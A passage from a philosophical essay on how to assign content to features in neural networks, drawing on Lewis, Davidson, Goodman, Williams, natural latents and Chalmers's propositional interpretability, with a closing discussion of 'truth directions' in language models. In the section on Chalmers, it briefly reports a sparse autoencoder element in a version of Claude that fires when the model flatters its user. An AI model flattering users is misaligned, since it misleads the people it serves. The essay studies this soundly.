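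*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling a state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It compares them with Harding's and treats her third criterion as redundant for beliefs. The four criteria help assess the results of the earlier experiments. The probe that ranked negated sentences backwards in the early layers of Llama fails on coherence, since a statement and its negation should not both count as true. The most general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found does well on uniformity, but steering with it made performance slightly worse, so it is unclear whether it meets the use criterion. The more specific directions do better on use and worse on uniformity. The criteria do not separate "true" from "what well-informed people accept", because researchers have to measure accuracy on statements whose truth they know.

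Function does help with another pair of labels that more data could not separate, "true" and "what the model itself takes to be true". If the direction has the function of being active on true statements but is active on a false one, the model mistakenly takes that statement to be true. Both labels are right, because "what the model itself takes to be true" describes the state's role in the model and "true" describes when the state is correct. If the direction has no such function, it may still show which statements the model accepts, but nothing about the direction itself makes its activity on a false statement an error.

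## Naturalness and the best overall interpretation

Theories of function left open several choices that seem to depend on how contrived a candidate content is. "Same shape, or a circle and an ellipse" fits a network's behaviour better than "same shape", but it looks artificial, as does "horse or cow at night" compared with "horse". A theory that explained what makes a content contrived, and why that counts against it, could settle such cases without appealing to training history. David Lewis proposed such a theory as part of interpretationism, which looks for the best overall interpretation of a system.

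### Interpreting a stranger

In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out what a stranger means and believes from behaviour alone. The interpreter can't work out either one before the other. A stranger who says a certain sentence whenever clouds gather may mean "It is about to rain" and usually be right, or mean "The sun is shining" and almost always be wrong. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should prefer an interpretation that makes the stranger's beliefs mostly true in the interpreter's own view.

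Lewis replied in "Radical Interpretation" (1974) and gave the interpreter much more information. In his example, which Chalmers retells, the interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl but nothing about his mind. Lewis states the problem as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest," where the rest is Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis also changed the principle of charity. Karl should have the beliefs that a reasonable person would form on his evidence, so an interpretation may credit him with mistakes if his evidence explains them. Lewis did not expect anyone to solve this problem for a real person, but Chalmers points out that researchers can come much closer with a neural network, because they know its weights and can find out what it would do in other conditions.

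Lewis's version of charity handles error better than a version that only maximises truth. Suppose the dog feature F17 is active on a plush toy. If charity maximises truth, "dog-shaped thing" is a better label than "dog", because it makes F17 correct about the toy. On Lewis's version "dog" remains acceptable, since a system that receives only pixels could reasonably mistake a realistic plush toy for a dog. But "dog-shaped thing" remains acceptable too. Charity excludes interpretations on which the network is wildly and inexplicably wrong, but it does little to decide among the rest.

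J. Robert G. Williams's *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007) explains why interpretationists about language are especially exposed to this problem. They first pair whole sentences with states of the world, for example by finding that people utter "It is raining" only when they believe that it is raining. They then look for a theory that yields these pairings by assigning something to each word. A word refers to whatever this theory assigns to it, and there is no separate reference relation to check the assignment against. Since the evidence concerns only whole sentences, a theory with permuted referents fits it as well as the ordinary one.

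In a network, pairs of inputs and answers play the role of sentences, and features play the role of words. A classifier's answers put some limits on what its features can mean, but they allow odd combinations, such as "horse or cow at night" and "horse or submarine", which together detect horses. Recording what activates each feature narrows the choice further. For a feature that seems to mean "dog", it still leaves interpretations that refer to something present wherever dogs are, and others that differ from "dog" only in which responses count as mistakes.

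### Why "green" beats its rival

Lewis's remedy was to hold that the correct interpretation is the best one, and that simplicity, as well as fit, helps make an interpretation good. Williams traces this idea to Lewis's account of laws of nature. Suppose physicists have a theory that predicts everything that ever happens, and someone adds a statement about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the longer theory fits the facts equally well. Lewis held that the added statement is not a law, because the best theory balances fit with simplicity and strength, and the addition makes the theory longer without enabling it to predict anything more.

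But length is easy to manipulate. One could invent a predicate for the property "being such that the longer theory holds" and replace the theory with one short sentence, "Something has that property". Similarly, a researcher could offer "blick", her own word for whatever activates F17, as the simplest possible label for that feature. Lewis avoided this problem by measuring length only after spelling out every term in a vocabulary of perfectly natural properties, the basic properties that physics aims to discover. Other properties are natural to the degree that they have short definitions in that vocabulary. Philosophers call the resulting theory of meaning reference magnetism because natural properties seem to attract reference.

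The standard illustration comes from Nelson Goodman. An image network that engineers will switch off for good in 2029 might have a feature G that is always active on green things and inactive on everything else. G could be labelled "green", or it could be labelled "grue", which applies to things that are green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Nothing G ever does will distinguish the two labels. If an investigator shows the network a blue vase in 2028, G will be inactive, which fits both. She can work out from the weights that G would also be inactive on a blue vase in 2031, but a defender of "grue" will reply that G's inactivity would then be an error.

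Suppose that defining "green" or "blue" in basic physical terms takes 40 symbols each, and stating the date takes 10. Defining "grue" requires all three, so it takes a little over 90 symbols. The labels "green" and "grue" fit G equally well, but "green" is the better interpretation because it is simpler.

Goodman had already noticed that counting symbols favours whatever vocabulary one starts with. Suppose someone grows up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things that are blue until 2030 and green afterwards. She can define "green" as "grue until 2030, then bleen", so by her count "green" is the more complicated word. Lewis needs some properties to be natural whether or not anyone has a word for them, so that her vocabulary is objectively the wrong place to start. Anyone who doubts that such properties exist has no reason to accept his verdict on G.

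### Who decides what is natural

Lewis left the list of perfectly natural properties to physics. This gives a clear answer for electric charge, but the labels that interpretability researchers use are far from physics. Nobody has defined "dog" in terms of particles, so claims about how long such a definition would be are conjectures. Being a dog is largely a matter of ancestry, whereas being a dog-shaped thing depends only on how matter is arranged at one time, so "dog-shaped thing" may well have the shorter physical definition. Lewis's official measure might therefore rank dog-shaped things as more natural than dogs, although biologists regard dogs as a much more natural grouping.

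Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers three ways to make reference magnetism more credible: treating some large-scale properties as natural in their own right, starting from comparisons of naturalness, or making the standard of naturalness parochial. The first two would let "dog" count as natural however long its definition is, but they give up definition length, the measure that made the theory informative. A parochial standard suits interpretability practice, where people judge labels by their own sense of what belongs together, but it is much less suitable for an inflationary theory of reference. A group with a different sense of similarity could then assign F17 a different content without being mistaken.

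Philosophers also disagree about how naturalness enters Lewis's theory. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that it matters to meaning only because it matters to rationality, and that the usual picture of natural properties as magnets for reference is only a useful rule of thumb by Lewis's own standards. On this reading, we interpret someone as thinking about green things because it is reasonable to expect the next emerald to be green and unreasonable to expect it to be grue. This version applies fairly well to networks. Researchers can train a network on a few examples and observe which new cases it groups with them, which shows which similarities guide its learning without appealing to physics. However, the properties that are natural for that network need not be natural in Lewis's sense.

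Logical words such as "not" and "every" have strange rival interpretations, just as predicates do. Sud (2023), in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, argues that Putnam's problem returns through these words if only the candidate meanings of predicates differ in naturalness. A defender of reference magnetism should therefore say that candidate meanings for logical words also differ in naturalness, though it is harder to see how physics could rank them.

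### When naturalness selects the wrong interpretation

These worries concern whether naturalness can single out an interpretation. Williams (2007) argues that it can also single out the wrong one, making reference perfectly determinate but incorrect.

His argument uses interpretations built out of numbers, which any consistent theory has, instead of permutations of the ordinary interpretation. A permuted interpretation of "cat" has to describe the cats first and then apply the permutation, so its definition will typically be longer than the ordinary one. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák, 2022) describes the arithmetical interpretation as an instance of a construction by the logician Leon Henkin. On this interpretation, "cat" applies to certain numbers, and everything people take to be obvious about cats is true of those numbers. The definition never mentions cats,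 so its length depends on the language and not on how cats are made.

Suppose the arithmetical interpretation of a whole language takes a million symbols to write down and the ordinary one takes half a million, because cats, pencils and puddles have fairly short physical definitions. The ordinary interpretation is then simpler. In a world that looks the same to its inhabitants but has many more layers of structure between the basic particles and the cats, the ordinary interpretation might take two million symbols. The arithmetical one would then be simpler, and it would fit just as well. In such worlds, which Williams calls Pythagorean, people's word "cat" would refer to numbers. This is absurd, and it is hard to be confident that our own world isn't Pythagorean.

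A causal constraint would exclude these interpretations, since numbers do not cause anyone to say "cat". But it does not solve a similar problem for networks. In the distance problem, neither fit nor causation excluded a label that covers just the images that activate F17. The weights leading up to F17 amount to a formula for those images. In a network with a few hundred weights, this formula is almost certainly shorter than any definition of "dog" in terms of particles. In a network with billions of weights, it may be longer. If simplicity measured in this way fixes content, F17 means a pattern of pixels in the small network, and adding enough weights makes it mean dogs. The theory needs a different measure of simplicity, or some reason to prefer contents in the world to patterns in the network's input.

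### Determinate reference without natural properties

Some interpretationists hope to do without naturalness. In *Value-based interpretationism*, Phillips (2023) proposes that interpretations can differ in their value to a linguistic community, and that this value helps select the right one. Her clearest case concerns performative speech acts, in which saying something brings it about. If the president says "I hereby appoint you Secretary of State" in the right circumstances, the person addressed has the job. Phillips thinks that the best explanation of the appointment cites the utterance, and that the utterance succeeds only if "I" refers to the person performing the act. On a permuted interpretation, "I" refers to someone or something else with no power to appoint anybody. This interpretation leaves the sentence's truth conditions unchanged, but it cannot explain how the appointment came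 about.

An obvious reply is that the truth conditions are enough, because the president's utterance works whenever it is true that he appoints her. Phillips answers that this is circular, since the sentence is true only if the appointment succeeds, and so its truth cannot explain the success. A stronger reply would be that the explanation can mention words without mentioning reference. Perhaps the rule is that an appointment takes place when a president utters a sentence of a certain form. Phillips would have to argue that no such rule could cover all the new promises, orders and resignations that people make.

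Even if she is right about language, her argument does not extend to features, because a feature such as F17 is not used to appoint people or make promises. The general idea does extend, since one could prefer whichever interpretation of a network explains most. But this returns us to the question of what content explains, and "dog" and "undetached dog part" explained the same things.

*Radical parochialism about reference* (2023) raises a different doubt, which would remain even if Lewis or Phillips had succeeded. There may be a fact about what each word refers to, but other relations between words and things would give sentences the same truth conditions. The paper argues that linguists' choice to build their theories on reference, and not on one of these other relations, reflects human interests rather than the nature of language. Applied to features, the argument would be that "represents"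 might pick out one definite relation between F17 and dogs, but researchers with other interests could use a relation that connects F17 to something else without losing any predictions.

Calvo Garzon's (1999) Glasgow doctoral thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, attacks the appeal to simplicity on psychological grounds. In response to Quine, Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright had argued that a simpler theory of reference may, under certain conditions, be more likely to be true. Calvo Garzon constructs a rival scheme that divides reference over parts of things and, he argues, has as simple a structure as the ordinary one. Wright also had a criterion of psychological simplicity, which would favour the scheme that requires less mental work from the speaker. Calvo Garzon thinks this criterion makes sense if people think in an inner language with separate symbols, because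 a theory of reference could then match the symbols that speakers actually use.

He contrasts this with Jeff Elman's recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a record of the earlier words in their activations. Such a network processes a sentence by moving through a space of activation states. Calvo Garzon argues that if human minds work like this, psychological simplicity favours neither the ordinary scheme nor the perverse one.

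The argument does not affect Lewis, who located simplicity in the properties themselves and not in the speaker's head, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn which scheme is easier for a network by looking inside it. How strong it is depends on whether networks have anything like separate symbols. If a model really used the elements of a sparse dictionary as units, one could again count how many of them each scheme requires. Dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree, however, which is a reason for caution about treating their elements as the model's own units.

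### Simple mappings and natural concepts

Interpretability researchers also prefer simple interpretations, but they usually mean that the mapping from activations to a concept should be linear or short. Lewis meant that the concept itself should be natural. These preferences are easy to confuse and can conflict.

Suppose one unit in a network records the temperature of a glass of water in degrees Celsius, at normal pressure. A concept mapping cuts the unit's range at certain points, and a linear probe can make only one cut. The table shows four concepts that one could read off this unit.

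| Concept | Where to cut | Linear mapping | Natural concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| above freezing point | 0 | yes | yes |
| hotter than 43.7 degrees | 43.7 | yes | no |
| liquid | 0 and 100 | no | yes |
| between 12 and 31, or between 58 and 77 | 12, 31, 58 and 77 | no | no |

Researchers who allow only linear probes will miss "liquid", one of the most important divisions in the temperature range, but will accept "hotter than 43.7 degrees", an arbitrary cutoff.

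The two preferences settle different questions. Restricting the mapping helps to decide which parts of a network count as vehicles, as it did when linear alignment maps recovered the algorithm that training had built into a network. It does not help to decide between rival labels for a single feature. "Green" and "grue" go with the same direction and threshold, so the mapping is equally simple for both. Naturalness favors "green", but it is a poor guide to vehicles, and even the two preferences together are not enough. The parasite feature for a subject's gender met both, since the mapping was linear and gender is a natural concept, yet the model did not use that feature to represent gender.

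### Natural abstractions

Lewis's naturalness would be more useful if we could detect it without a finished physics. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an attempt at something like this for AI alignment. According to the hypothesis, the world's structure makes some summaries of its details better than others, so a wide range of learning systems, including people and neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If this is true, "dog" is a better candidate for a feature's meaning than "grue", which a good learner wouldn't need.

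Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a precise form. A latent is a variable that a learner posits to explain its observations. Call the observations *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and the latent Λ. In the simplest case Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
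- **Redundancy.** Λ can be worked out from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two batches of 1,000 flips. Either batch is almost certainly enough to tell which kind of coin it is. Once we know the kind, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. The coin's bias is therefore a natural latent, to a very good approximation. The result of the first flip is not a natural latent, because we cannot infer it from the second batch.

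Now suppose a second learner makes the same predictions about the flips but explains them with some other latent, *M*, which also makes the two batches independent. Wentworth and Lorell show that *M* must contain the bias. In the exact case, Λ is a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> and also a function of *X*<sub>2</sub>. Given *M*, anything computed from *X*<sub>1</sub> is independent of anything computed from *X*<sub>2</sub>, so Λ is independent of itself. This is possible only if *M* fixes the value of Λ.

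This improves on counting symbols because it gives a reason why two systems should share a concept and does not depend on a choice of vocabulary. But the two learners must agree in their predictions, and few everyday concepts meet both requirements even approximately. For example, an animal's front and back halves are not independent given its species, since both also depend on its age and coat colour. Even when the theorem applies, Λ need only be recoverable from *M* in some way, and need not be a direction or any other single feature.

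### Do networks converge?

A more direct test is to compare networks with one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of different networks are converging as the networks improve, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. Using pictures with captions, they measured how much each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model's activation space overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's space. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the neighbours still differed, and they left open how to interpret that score.

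Later evidence is mixed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between the vectors that different models assign to texts, without using any matched pairs. This could work only if the geometries had something in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

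Even full convergence between models would not by itself settle what their features represent. The translator is good evidence against permuted labels between two models, because a permuted dictionary would not preserve the geometry, but it does not connect either model to the world. An early version of this issue arose when Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell compared networks by listing the distances between all the representations inside each one and checking whether the lists agreed. Paul Churchland took this as the basis for a robust theory of translation between networks. Calvo Garzon replies that the measure still allows several translations of one network into another. His reply is weaker for large models, because their thousands of uneven distances allow fewer alternative translations. But if every network represents undetached dog parts wherever we think it represents dogs, their geometries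 will still agree perfectly.

Networks could also converge on the same features without converging on human concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues changed photographs so slightly that people saw no difference but a classifier gave the wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog. They labelled these photographs with the wrong answers and trained a new network on them. Although the training labels looked wrong to people, the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The patterns people couldn't see must therefore carry real information about cats and dogs, and the new network had learned to use them.

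These patterns are a problem for anyone who equates natural concepts with useful ones, because they are predictive and more than one network learns them, yet no human language has a word for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. They still conjecture, in what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. They think there is something to understand because the world has regularities, training data inherit them, and a network generalises only insofar as it learns them.

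The two claims are compatible if people can learn new concepts, as Ayonrinde proposes in a companion paper on teaching machine concepts to humans. A feature could then have a meaning that we don't yet have a word for. But the best interpretation of a feature may be one that no present-day researcher would think of testing. In that case, choosing the most natural label from a list of English words will give a determinate but wrong answer.

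### Chalmers on propositional interpretability

Interpretationists assign contents to a whole system at once, and most of these contents are whole thoughts rather than single concepts. Chalmers wants interpretability research to do the same. He calls this propositional interpretability, because it aims to describe an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win. His long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, a simple log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

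Chalmers proposes generalised propositional attitudes without insisting that AI systems have minds. A system can have these attitudes without consciousness, and they might include a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. He also allows for propositions that no human sentence expresses and suggests that new notation might capture them, at least imperfectly. He responds to the worry that content depends on a system's surroundings by suggesting that an interpreter can add facts about the environment to the evidence, or settle for narrower contents such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

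Current methods fall well short of producing a log. Researchers have found the part of a language model that matters most to its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed it so that the model answers "Rome". The altered model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests a changed belief. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter who wants the best overall account has to decide whether the model has a belief with gaps or only a changed habit of completing sentences. Chalmers also notes that a sparse autoencoder trained on a version of Claude had an element that is active when the model flatters its user. A model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so the element may indicate a trait of the model rather than something the model represents.

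*Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft in progress by Tsvetkov, gives a sceptical assessment. Her first objection is that the evidence supports separate concepts and not propositions. Researchers trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and their probes could then read the discs' positions from its activations. Tsvetkov replies that the network may encode a square's location and its colour separately, and that the probe combines them.

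The best counterexample Tsvetkov considers concerns pairs of sentences such as "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos". Researchers found that a language model adds one vector, a kind of tag, to its vectors for "Bob" and "Peru", and a different tag to those for "Alice" and "Laos". A probe can use the tags to recover who lives where. Tsvetkov compares this to putting one label on two files, which does not merge their contents. She points out that nothing in the tagged vectors stands for the relation of living somewhere. A mechanism that joined all the parts into one structure would satisfy her.

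That demand seems too strong from an interpretationist's point of view. If later layers use the tags to answer questions about Bob, the model treats Bob and Peru as belonging together, and the best interpretation has to accommodate this. The separateness of the tags is a weak objection, since a written sentence also consists of separate words. The missing relation is a better objection, because the same tags would fit "Bob lives in Peru" and "Bob comes from Peru". Unless something else in the model distinguishes the two propositions, the choice between them is open.

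Tsvetkov's second objection is that ambiguity about concepts multiplies the number of interpretations. Networks store more features than they have units, so the directions for different features overlap, and one activation state can lie partly along many of them. The concepts can then combine into different propositions, and each proposition can be the object of different attitudes. With three candidates for each of two concepts and two candidate attitudes, there are already 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 readings. This is a fair warning, but combining concepts also helps rule readings out. A whole thought affects what the system does next, and a reading that gets one concept wrong will usually lead to wrong predictions about its behavior.

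Tsvetkov's third objection is that a thought log would be endless. Whoever believes that a move will win arguably also believes that the move will win or the moon is made of cheese, and so on. Chalmers proposes to record only active judgements, or only the most significant ones, but she does not think that filtering easily solves the problem. Even if this is a good objection to thought logs, it does not make content indeterminate. If a system has infinitely many beliefs, there is still a fact about each of them, and the difficulty is choosing which to record.

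### Is truth a natural candidate?

On a deflationary view of truth, "widely asserted" might be a more natural interpretation of the truth direction than "true" by Lewis's measure, even though "true" is the shorter word. True statements share no underlying nature on this view, so defining "true" in basic terms means listing the conditions under which each statement holds. "Widely asserted" is complicated too, but it has a single definition in terms of what people say and write.

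Natural latents support the same conclusion, for a clearer reason. Suppose half of a set of false statements are popular myths, which 80% of writers assert, and the other half are slips, which 2% assert. A randomly chosen writer asserts a randomly chosen statement from the set 41% of the time. But if we learn that one writer asserts it, it is probably a myth, and the chance that a second writer asserts it rises to 78%. The statement's truth value does not make the two writers independent, so it fails the mediation condition. The share of writers who assert the statement does make them independent, and we can estimate that share from any large sample of texts. A model that predicts these texts perfectly must therefore contain the share in some form, but the theorem does not require it to contain the truth value as well.

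Encyclopedias and self-help books repeat different claims, so a good text predictor needs to track how widely each kind of source asserts a claim. What careful writers assert will closely follow the truth on most topics, which may be why the directions in trained models work as well as they do. "What careful writers assert" is therefore a better label for these directions than "widely asserted", and it differs from "true" only where careful writers are wrong.

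Chalmers's distinction between attitude and content suggests that the truth direction may mark an attitude, judging, rather than stand for a concept. When the direction is active on "Paris is in France", the entry in a thought log might be a judgement that Paris is in France. The direction's activity would then be mistaken when the statement is false, just as a belief is, and we would not have to choose between "true" and "widely asserted" as its content. Tsvetkov doubts that attitudes correspond so neatly to single directions, citing evidence that refusal, which seemed to have one direction, involves several independent ones. We would also still have to decide which attitude the direction marks, since judging a statement differs from supposing it and from expecting other people to say it.

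Steering is one way to separate these attitudes. If a direction marks judgement, amplifying it should make the model act on a statement, and this should hold across topics. By that test, the most general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found is a weak candidate for marking what the model accepts, because steering with it did not help the model.
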